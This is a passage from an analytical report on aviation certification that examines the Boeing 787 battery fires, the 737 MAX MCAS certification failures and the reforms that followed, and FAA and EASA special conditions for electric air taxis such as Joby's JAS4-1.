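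In January 2007, three months before it published the draft special conditions, the FAA approved the certification plan for the electrical system and allowed Boeing to start the work. Boeing had to keep the plan up to date. FAA staff and Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA both reviewed the safety assessment, and neither group challenged the assumption about a single cell. The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011.

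### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 that had flown only 169 hours arrived in Boston from Tokyo. After the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found the APU battery smoking heavily, with two flames about eight centimetres long at its connector. All eight cells had gone into thermal runaway. Firefighters removed the battery about 80 minutes after the first call, and one of them suffered a minor burn.

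The smoke reached the cabin because the battery failure disabled the ventilation system, which Boeing had counted on to limit the effects of such a failure. The valves that should have directed the smoke overboard needed electricity. With the engines off, the APU was the only source of power, and it shut down when its battery failed.

In *Boeing 787 Design and Production Review* on 11 January, FAA administrator Michael Huerta announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems and said the agency believed the 787 was safe. Five days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight within Japan. The pilots received a smoke warning after climbing above 32,000 feet and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides.

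Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s on 16 January. The same day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that prohibited further flights until operators had modified the battery system or taken other action the agency approved. The directive directly affected six aircraft at one US airline, and authorities elsewhere grounded the rest.

### Two failures in 52,000 hours

By the second failure, the 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours. At one event in 10 million hours, the expected number of events is:

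λ = 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ λ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.000013

That is about one in 75,000. The calculation applies the prediction to the whole aircraft, as the NTSB did when it compared the prediction with the fleet's hours. Two failures would still have been very unlikely if Boeing's figure had applied to each battery or even each cell.

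| What the predicted rate applies to | Expected events in 51,662 hours | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| The whole aircraft | 0.0052 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| Each of its two batteries | 0.010 | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Each of its 16 cells | 0.083 | About 1 in 310 |

The observed rate was one event in about 26,000 hours, or 387 times the prediction. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about one in 213,000 hours, or 47 times the prediction. The failures may have had a common cause, such as cold weather or a manufacturing defect. If so, they were not independent, and the probability of one in 75,000 is too low. But the prediction would still have been wrong, because it made no allowance for such a cause.

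The result for fire was worse. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, but a battery caught fire in Boston before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

### What the investigators found

The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit in one cell of the Boston battery led to thermal runaway in the other cells. It could not determine what caused the short circuit because the heat had destroyed too much of the evidence. In its statement of probable cause, it attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this during certification.

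The investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment neither explicitly stated nor justified the single-cell assumption. Boeing had also given its suppliers no requirement for how the battery should perform with one cell in thermal runaway, so the specification did not require a test of that condition. Boeing said it had used draft FAA guidance, which advised extra caution in the analysis or the design when an important assumption could not be fully justified.

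The investigators saw workers at GS Yuasa's factory flatten round windings of foil by hand, which wrinkled the foil. Welding near open cells produced metal particles, and the scanner that checked finished cells could not reliably show small defects. Thales had audited the factory twice without identifying these problems. Boeing and the FAA had not audited it before the fire. The FAA's Seattle office had regarded the battery as a redundant system, so the agency's procedure for choosing suppliers to inspect did not select GS Yuasa.

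The documents the FAA had agreed with Boeing did not link each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and tests. Investigators reviewed minutes of the monthly meetings between the FAA and Boeing and found no discussion of the assumption or of how Boeing would test it. The NTSB thought the missing links had probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see that it needed a thermal runaway test.

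The French accident investigation agency, which took part with Thales as its adviser, agreed that a short circuit had set off the runaway but disputed much of the evidence about what might have caused the short circuit. It objected that nobody had found foreign particles in the failed battery or shown that wrinkles led to deposits of lithium. It also argued that American tests in which a rivet reached 157°C had drawn more power than the battery's specification allowed. The NTSB said the tests had stayed within the discharge rate required at the time of certification. The dispute is about why a cell failed, so it does not affect the finding that Boeing had wrongly assumed the failure would stay in that cell.

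### The requirement, the test or the state of knowledge

The wording of the special conditions does not seem to have been the main problem. Condition 2 prohibited thermal runaway, and condition 6 mentioned short circuits of individual cells. A battery that met both would not have burned as the one in Boston did.

The text did have weaknesses. Taken literally, condition 2 ruled out runaway in even one cell, but the FAA accepted an assessment in which a cell would occasionally short-circuit and vent. Boeing and the FAA had evidently settled for a lower standard than the wording required, and the condition did not define that standard. The conditions also emphasized preventing a battery fire more than containing one, and did not require the steel enclosure that Boeing later added.

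The greater fault was in the means of compliance. GS Yuasa's nail test used an earlier version of the battery, at about the temperature of a normal flight, and the battery's case was not connected to the aircraft's electrical ground. After the failures, the Japanese investigators and Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company working for the NTSB, repeated the test under different conditions.

| Nail test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did other cells go into runaway? |
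|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories | About 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C | No | Yes, all of them |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

Heat alone could make the failure spread, and grounding could also do so in the Japanese tests. Japan's accident investigation board, JTSB (2014), explained the effect of grounding in a recommendation to the FAA. At Takamatsu, a failing cell had very likely touched a metal bar inside the battery, which allowed high currents to flow.

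The second row of the table shows that a single, more realistic test might not have revealed the danger. Underwriters Laboratories fitted a ground wire like the aircraft's and used a temperature typical of flight, but the runaway still stayed in one cell. The set-up left out some of the aircraft's other ground connections, which may explain the result. To find the danger reliably, GS Yuasa would have had to repeat the test on several batteries, installed as on the aircraft and at the worst temperatures they might be exposed to.

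Limited knowledge is a partial excuse. Nobody seems to have foreseen the importance of the ground wire, and the cause of the short circuits remained uncertain even after two national investigations. A Boeing representative told an NTSB hearing that the company had used state-of-the-art tests and that no runaway had spread in them.

The general danger was already known. In March 2006, the FAA wrote in an issue paper that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures leading to thermal runaway. In November 2006, a 787 development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009, a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, most likely after an internal short circuit. The companies redesigned the battery after each event, mainly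 to prevent improper charging. Boeing then treated the 2009 event as further evidence that runaway would not spread, although the test was not designed to investigate that.

Boeing could have asked what would happen if the assumption about the other seven cells was wrong, and designed the installation to survive the loss of all eight, without knowing why a cell might short-circuit. The FAA had written a largely sound requirement but accepted an unsound test as proof that the battery met it. An authority that relies on special conditions therefore has to examine the evidence for compliance as critically as the wording of the conditions, and for new technology that may take expertise it does not have. The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in a panel of independent experts, where practicable, early in the certification of new technology.

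### The redesign

On 12 March 2013 the FAA approved Boeing's plan for certifying a new battery system, and on 19 April it approved the modifications. Boeing reduced the voltage range to put less stress on the cells, wrapped each one in electrical insulation, and improved the drainage of condensation. To stop a failure from spreading, it added vents to the battery case and more insulation between the cells. It put the case in a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a titanium duct to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery fails, a metal disc bursts and releases the gas and heat overboard.

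The enclosure and duct were the most important change, because they should protect the aircraft even if the engineers are wrong about what makes a cell fail. They also met the pilots' union's 2007 request to keep the gases out of the cabin. Boeing certified the new system against the existing special conditions, but this time its tests were consistent with what the NTSB later recommended. Ethiopian Airlines resumed flights first, on 27 April (AINonline, 2014), about 100 days after the grounding.

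According to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014), a battery cell failed within a year of the redesign. On 14 January 2014, a technician preparing a Japan Airlines 787 for departure from Narita noticed white smoke rising from under the fuselage. One cell of the main battery had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the electrolyte. Boeing had not eliminated cell failures, but this one did far less harm than those of 2013.

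The FAA also began to change the test standard. In 2008, RTCA, the aviation standards body, had published DO-311, a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa had sat on the committee that wrote it. In August 2014, the FAA told the NTSB that it was working with RTCA to revise the standard and include a test that forces one cell into runaway. Until the revision was finished, the FAA would specify acceptable tests for new designs in issue papers. It was also surveying batteries it had already approved to see which needed more testing.

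The NTSB welcomed this but worried that a standard for batteries alone might overlook the effects of installation, such as that of the ground wire. The FAA also continued to use special conditions for other kinds of lithium batteries. In 2017, it issued a set for non-rechargeable ones on the 787-9, a later model.

### A defence of the system

Nobody died, and the only reported injuries were minor ones to a firefighter and four passengers. In Boston, the fire damaged equipment within about half a metre of the battery but none of the aircraft's primary structure. Authorities grounded the fleet nine days after the first failure, on the same day as the second, before investigators had found the cause. The manufacturer had to change the design before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

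The FAA and Boeing also jointly reviewed the whole aircraft. The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team's *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014) found that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety, and that both organisations had effective processes for correcting problems. An FAA manager and a Boeing engineer co-chaired the team, so the two organisations were largely judging their own work. Even so, Huerta acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA-Boeing review declares 787 safe, suggests quality-control changes* (2014) that the team had found problems in manufacturing and in the FAA's oversight.

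The quick grounding is the best argument for the system, since it limited the damage from a mistake that certification had missed. But the grounding depended on the failures being visible and on the aircraft surviving them, which was partly luck. The Takamatsu flight was over Japan, close to an airport, and the Boston battery failed 21 minutes after the aircraft landed from a flight of about 12 hours.

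## The Boeing 737 MAX: a new function that was not treated as novel

The FAA wrote special conditions for the 787 battery because it saw a gap in its rules, but it never properly asked whether the Boeing 737 MAX also fell outside them. The MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing presented MCAS to regulators as an addition to an existing system. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

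### How a new model keeps old rules

When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft in the United States, section 21.101 of the certification rules, known as the changed-product rule, governs how much of the aircraft the FAA examines again. The change, and every area it affects, must meet the general rules in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer can still use an older version of a rule if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, or if the newer version would be impractical or add little to safety. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, section 21.19 requires a new type certificate.

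The European rule works similarly. Under EASA's guidance, *Annex I to ED Decision 2017/024/R* (2017), an applicant that wants to use older standards makes the first classification of its change as significant or not, and EASA checks that classification. Applicants must add earlier changes to the new one, to keep them from dividing a large change into small ones. A 5 per cent weight increase that follows increases of 4 and 3 per cent counts as about 12 per cent. EASA also applies newer standards or special conditions to any novel features of a changed design. A derivative can therefore receive special conditions like any other aircraft, but only if somebody notices that it needs them.

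The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. After the crashes, the FAA asked Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, and 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification of the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. But the guidance on when a change requires a new certificate concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or in the pilots' role as substantial.

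The rule also left out the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, a part that later failed. The FAA looked at changes and the areas they affected, but these sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected them. Because MCAS relied on their readings, a sensor fault could do much more harm than before. The panel recommended that authorities also examine the areas that affect a change.

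An applicant that presents a change as small can reuse old evidence, meet older standards where the exceptions apply, and spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots. The rule has a sound purpose, since manufacturers would probably make fewer improvements if each one meant certifying the whole aircraft again. But it also gives applicants a reason to play down the changes the authority most needs to know about. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than level B training, the second of five levels, which they could complete with lectures or a computer course instead of a flight simulator.

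### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At a high angle, engine thrust could raise the nose further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight high-speed turn that Boeing had to fly for certification, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, although the rules required a smooth response.

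Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but eventually chose software, called MCAS. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, balancing the aircraft so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. They use the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser, to raise or lower the nose from moment to moment.

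The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would lower the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do so repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests, it found the aircraft's behaviour near a stall unacceptable and extended MCAS to low speeds, which meant giving the software more power to turn the nose down. Boeing made the change in 2016 but submitted no documents detailing it to the FAA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

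Boeing counted on the pilots to deal with a false activation. It assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome a false activation without difficulty. Its assumption that they would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect, and the review panel could find no studies to support it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing never told the FAA about this test, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic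 staff.

Boeing's probability calculation was also weak. It rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, so the probability could be no higher than one in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷). To reach that figure, it multiplied the failure rate by the chance, which it put at one in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

A failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, a thousand times the limit, would therefore have been acceptable. The panel thought the factor of one in 1,000 was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation. Both crashes happened within minutes of take-off on routine flights.

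One analysis did classify the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but the risk was accepted because the failure was considered extremely remote. The ban on single catastrophic failures applies even to rare ones, so an FAA engineer might have objected. The analysis never reached the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

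### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the emailed minutes, which the House committee obtained, they were concerned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser automatically. It wanted a presentation to EASA to match this description. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

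Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system, by name, and had called it new. The committee accepted that the FAA had received such information and that describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. No senior executives attended the 2013 meeting, but the minutes show why the employees preferred that description, and it seems to have worked. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not make MCAS an area of emphasis because Boeing had presented it as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely activate.

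The FAA's flight-test staff knew that the 2016 changes had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers did not, according to a timeline of the certification by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020). On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA official responsible later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the redesign, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

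### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but the order did not mention MCAS.

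The FAA began questioning Boeing in detail about MCAS in January 2019. In a draft report, its staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. As in the first crash, a sensor had given a false reading. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash. It had grounded the 787 nine days after the first battery fire, although nobody had died.

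### The missing issue paper

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, not to trim the aircraft. The panel called this "using the control surface in a new way that the regulations never accounted for". It found that the FAA should have opened an issue paper, its formal record of a certification question, and probably would have if its technical staff had known the details. The panel thought one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, leaving the pilots unable to hold the nose up.

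An issue paper might not have led to a special condition. The panel recommended that the FAA respond to any novel use of a control surface by considering a new means of compliance under the existing rules or, if those rules were inadequate, a special condition. The rules for airliners already covered systems that artificially improve an aircraft's stability, and the general limits on failures applied to MCAS too. FAA engineers could reasonably have concluded that the rules were adequate and asked for better evidence, such as tests of a false activation with ordinary airline pilots. Any of these outcomes would have required them to understand what MCAS could do.

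How closely the FAA examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS depended on how new the system appeared to be. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported the inspector general's finding that the FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. There is still some truth in the view that the real problem was a poor safety assessment and that the word "novel" mattered little, because a second sensor and realistic assumptions about pilots would have helped whether or not anybody called MCAS new.

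Recognising a novel feature requires knowledge of both the design and the assumptions behind the rules. The applicant knows the design long before the authority does, as an AI developer does with a new model's capabilities. The authority's specialists are better placed to know the assumptions. In the case of MCAS, Boeing had a commercial reason not to raise the question of whether it was novel, and the FAA's information was scattered across documents and among offices that did not communicate well.

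### Delegation

At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the organisation that made delegated findings for the FAA. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and later added more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but then delegated those as well. The FAA engineer who recommended this told the inspector general that he had not known about the increase in MCAS's power. The FAA therefore relied on incomplete information when it decided not to review the documents itself, and that decision made it less likely to discover what it had missed.

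The review panel did not object to delegation, which most aviation authorities use and which gives them access to expertise they could not easily hire. It found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. Boeing also expected these engineers to try to settle questions internally before contacting the agency, and to file a summary of any conversation with it. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

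### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure requirements are now in section 44704 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. They apply to companies that hold or want a type certificate for a transport category airplane, even where the FAA has delegated the work. The company must tell the FAA about:

- any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed
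- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- the safety assessments of these systems.

Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS under the first item, whatever it called the system. The second item would probably have applied too, since the review panel thought that without the software, the MAX might not have met the handling rules at high speed.

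The company must also report any later design change that would materially alter what it has disclosed. The FAA must set several milestones during certification to assess whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual. A milestone after the 2016 redesign would have given the agency's engineers a chance to reconsider MCAS. Pilots' manuals must now describe such systems and explain what to do if they malfunction. The FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each knowing violation, a small sum for an aircraft manufacturer. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a company's behalf.

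The act restricted delegation but did not abolish it. For a critical feature of an airliner, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance, unless the task is routine. It must also individually approve the people whom large manufacturers choose to act on the FAA's behalf. Congress required a panel of experts to review safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

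The FAA now has stronger powers to demand information, but the reforms were still incomplete in 2026. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, made 14 recommendations, some of which overlapped with the act. The FAA accepted them all but expected many to take almost five years, partly because it wanted to coordinate with foreign authorities. Two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the changed-product rule so that it deals with new technology in older models. That rule had given Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a small change. The other concerned the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft and what training they need.

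### Would the European method have caught it?

EASA uses its "level of involvement" method to decide which parts of a project it will examine itself. The applicant divides the work of showing compliance into items and proposes how closely EASA should look at each. EASA then decides based on the item's novelty and complexity, the applicant's past performance, and the harm that an undetected failure to comply could cause. It puts each item in one of four risk classes. The amount of work on handling and on how pilots interact with the aircraft depends on the class.

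| Risk class | Flight tests of handling | Tests of how pilots use the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No EASA involvement | No EASA involvement |
| 2 | EASA crew takes part in a small number of tests | EASA reviews the applicant's proposed methods |
| 3 | EASA crew takes part in an agreed selection | EASA also joins selected flights and simulator sessions |
| 4 | EASA crew takes part in a large number | EASA takes part in everything needed to establish compliance |

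In its guidance on the method, EASA (2024) classifies an item as critical if the change affects how the aircraft handles, including through its flight-control functions. An applicant that does not yet know whether the change affects handling must assume that it does. MCAS would have been classified as critical from the beginning, even as an addition to Speed Trim, because its purpose was to change how the aircraft handled.

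But the risk class also depends on the other criteria. If EASA had accepted Boeing's description, it might have seen MCAS as a simple extension of a familiar function by an experienced manufacturer and put it in a low class. With a full account of the 2016 version, EASA would probably have rated both novelty and complexity as high, because the software used the stabiliser in a new way and its safety depended on a sensor, a computer and the reactions of a surprised pilot. In class 3 or 4, EASA's staff would have joined simulator sessions on how pilots used the system, but Boeing designed no such tests for MCAS.

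The review panel's comments support the more favourable answer. The panel noted that other authorities had published guidelines on what applicants must show them, typically based on criticality, novelty and past experience. It thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a Boeing 767 tanker.

There are also reasons for doubt. EASA helped review how Boeing developed the MAX's systems, and this did not prevent the accidents, though as a foreign authority EASA relied heavily on the FAA's work. EASA first published this guidance in July 2019, after the crashes, so the MAX did not directly test it. Under the European method, EASA may inspect any compliance data, but it has to know what to ask for, and it depends on the applicant to report changes that could affect its involvement.

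The criticality criterion would have been the most useful part of the method because it did not require anyone to agree that MCAS was new. The American disclosure law has the same advantage. Boeing's employees could plausibly call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim, but they could not have denied that it moved the stabiliser without a pilot command.

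## Electric air taxis: when the whole aircraft is new

Electric air taxis, which the industry calls eVTOLs (for electric vertical take-off and landing), are small battery-powered aircraft that take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings like an airplane. Their novelty was obvious, whereas with MCAS the difficulty was getting the FAA to see that something was new. The problem with eVTOLs was that special conditions fill gaps in a set of rules, and neither the FAA nor EASA had a set of rules for this kind of aircraft.

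### Neither airplane nor helicopter

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, has been trying to certify an air taxi called the JAS4-1 since 2018. It carries a pilot and four passengers and weighs up to 4,800 pounds (about 2,200 kilograms) at take-off. It has six electric engines with five-bladed propellers, a conventional wing and a V-shaped tail. The engines tilt, so the propellers hold the aircraft up during take-off and landing and pull it forward in cruise. During the transition between vertical flight and cruise, the propellers and the wing share the weight.

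The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2024), the final requirements for this aircraft, explain why many existing rules did not fit. For example, the older rules on engine failure refer to a "loss of thrust", meaning that an engine has stopped completely. On Joby's aircraft, a single computerised system controls both the flight path and the propellers. A fault could stop a propeller, but it could also produce more thrust than the pilot wanted or leave an engine pointing in the wrong direction. The FAA replaced the old term with "critical change of thrust", which covers both the amount of thrust and its direction, and had to revise the requirements for take-off, climb, trim and landing to match.

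Emergency landings posed a similar problem. The rules for small airplanes rely on their ability to glide without power, and the rules for small helicopters rely on autorotation, a controlled descent in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. A hovering air taxi is moving too slowly for its wing to support it, so the FAA wrote a more general requirement for a controlled emergency landing. If the aircraft can no longer produce enough thrust to keep flying safely, for instance because the battery is empty, the pilot must still be able to steer it towards a landing area, and the design must reasonably protect the occupants from serious injury.

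For other subjects, the FAA combined the small-airplane and helicopter rules. It took from the helicopter rules a requirement that the aircraft be able to land safely in a 17-knot wind from any direction. It also drew on them to protect against ground resonance and similar instabilities, in which the movements of a rotor and the airframe reinforce each other. It based the structural design requirements on the small-airplane rules, but had to add loads for when the propellers tilt. Those rules also require engineers to consider service history when they choose the manoeuvres a structure must withstand. Joby's aircraft had none, so the FAA decided that experience with both small airplanes and helicopters should count.

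When the FAA wrote special conditions for the A350's sidesticks, it could leave the rules for engines and cabins unchanged. On an air taxi, the propellers supply lift, thrust and much of the control, so a new requirement for any of these functions affects the others, and adding a few conditions to the existing rules would not be enough.

### One special condition for a whole class

By 2019 EASA had received several applications for aircraft of this kind but had no certification specifications for them. It therefore developed the *Special Condition for small-category VTOL aircraft* (2019), usually called SC-VTOL, which it described as "a complete set of dedicated technical specifications". EASA published a draft in October 2018, received more than 1,000 comments on it, and issued the final text on 2 July 2019.

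Unlike the special conditions in earlier sections, SC-VTOL covers a whole class of aircraft. It initially applied to aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 3,175 kilograms, according to AIN's *EASA Issues Special Condition To Govern VTOL Aircraft* (2019). Parts of it come from the European rules for small airplanes and small helicopters. Like the current small-airplane rules, it mostly sets objectives. For example, one provision requires that vibration not damage the structure within a defined range of flight conditions, but doesn't specify how the applicant must build or test the structure.

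EASA put the detail into separate means of compliance, as sUAS News' *EASA second publication of means of compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2022) described. The first set appeared in May 2020, almost eleven months after SC-VTOL, and EASA was still issuing and revising others in June 2023. An applicant in 2019 therefore knew what its aircraft had to achieve but had no published method for proving much of it. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024), which combines the special condition with the means of compliance, is 244 pages long.

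In June 2024 EASA published a second version, the *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft*, which includes the first results of talks with the FAA on bringing their requirements closer together. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) took over the original SC-VTOL when the country left the EU system and has used it for several projects. Like EASA, it concluded from experience that the text needed revision.

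### The FAA changes its route

The FAA could treat winged air taxis as small airplanes and add special conditions, under section 21.17(a) of its certification rules, or treat them as a special class, under section 21.17(b). For a special class, the FAA selects the appropriate parts of its rules for airplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers, and adds new criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

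The choice was difficult because the FAA had defined a category called powered-lift in 1997 and created a pilot rating for it, but had never written airworthiness standards or operating rules. The category covers aircraft that rely mainly on their engines for vertical take-off, landing and slow flight, and on wings for horizontal flight.

Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* sets out the arguments on each side. Supporters of the small-airplane route pointed out that these aircraft fly like airplanes most of the time. They also argued that the FAA had recently rewritten its small-airplane rules to accommodate new technology, and that special conditions could cover anything those rules didn't. They thought this route would be the fastest way to certify the aircraft and put them into service. Opponents, including managers, engineers and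 lawyers, replied that the aircraft clearly met the definition of powered-lift.

The FAA's leadership favoured the small-airplane route from 2018. It tried to abolish the powered-lift category in 2021, according to FLYING's *DOT*, an article about a later audit. The FAA agreed certification bases with Joby and other companies on the understanding that the small-airplane route would apply. In April 2022, the agency switched to the special-class route, which meant writing a full set of criteria for each model, as The Air Current reported. It announced the decision in May, after several changes of senior staff.

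A June 2023 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the FAA had made limited progress for more than four years in deciding which route to use. It attributed this to the lack of powered-lift standards, which had led to "significant internal debates", and to poor management and communication. Seven of the ten FAA employees the auditors asked about the small-airplane route were frustrated by their leaders' insistence on it. The sample was small, but an internal FAA assessment from December 2021 found similar discontent. Many respondents said that senior managers had let personal bias override the work of experts, and some were afraid to raise problems.

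The FAA accepted the inspector general's four recommendations but disputed part of the account, saying that its wide-ranging discussions had not harmed the applicants' programmes. Several applicants told the auditors that the change had surprised them, and some worried about their schedules. The FAA also had to reissue the certification bases of Joby, Archer and the German company Lilium.

The small-airplane route had a practical advantage because pilot and operating rules for airplanes already existed. Under FAA regulations, powered-lift aircraft could not carry passengers or cargo commercially. Their pilots needed experience in civil powered-lift aircraft, but the FAA had never certified one. The special-class route therefore required two further rule changes, which the FAA proposed in December 2022 and June 2023. The agency had started work on commercial operations in 2017 but abandoned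 it in 2021. Its technical staff told the auditors that finishing that work would have kept the agency on schedule.

### Joby's eight years

Joby applied for its type certificate on 2 November 2018 and did not complete certification within the three-year limit. The FAA extended the application, so the applicable rules became those in effect in June 2022.

| Date | Event | Time since application |
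|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | FAA switches to the special-class route | 3 years 5 months |
| 14 June 2022 | New date for the rules that apply | 3 years 7 months |
| 8 November 2022 | FAA proposes criteria for the JAS4-1 | 4 years |
| 21 February 2024 | FAA approves Joby's certification plans | 5 years 3 months |
| 8 March 2024 | FAA publishes the final criteria | 5 years 4 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Joby still has no date for a certificate | 8 years |

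The final criteria were the first for any passenger-carrying eVTOL, according to AIN's *FAA Finalizes Airworthiness Criteria for Joby's eVTOL Aircraft* (2024). They came four years and eight months after SC-VTOL. As with the 787, the FAA approved the certification plans before it published the final requirements, though this time only 16 days earlier.

Joby then expected to have the aircraft certified and in operation by the end of 2025, MRO Business Today reported. That November, however, the company was only beginning to test the electrical systems of the first aircraft it had built for the FAA's flight tests, according to its announcement, *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025). The aircraft began flying in early 2026.

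Joby divides certification into five stages and reports how much of the fourth it and the FAA have each completed. Progress has been uneven. The share the FAA had completed rose by a record 18 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026), but by only five points in the eight months after February 2026. At the end of that month, Joby had completed 80 per cent of its work on the stage and the FAA 73 per cent, according to Barchart's *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification, Should You Buy the eVTOL Stock*, an article for investors. Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* gave the figures as 83 and 78 per cent by 30 October.

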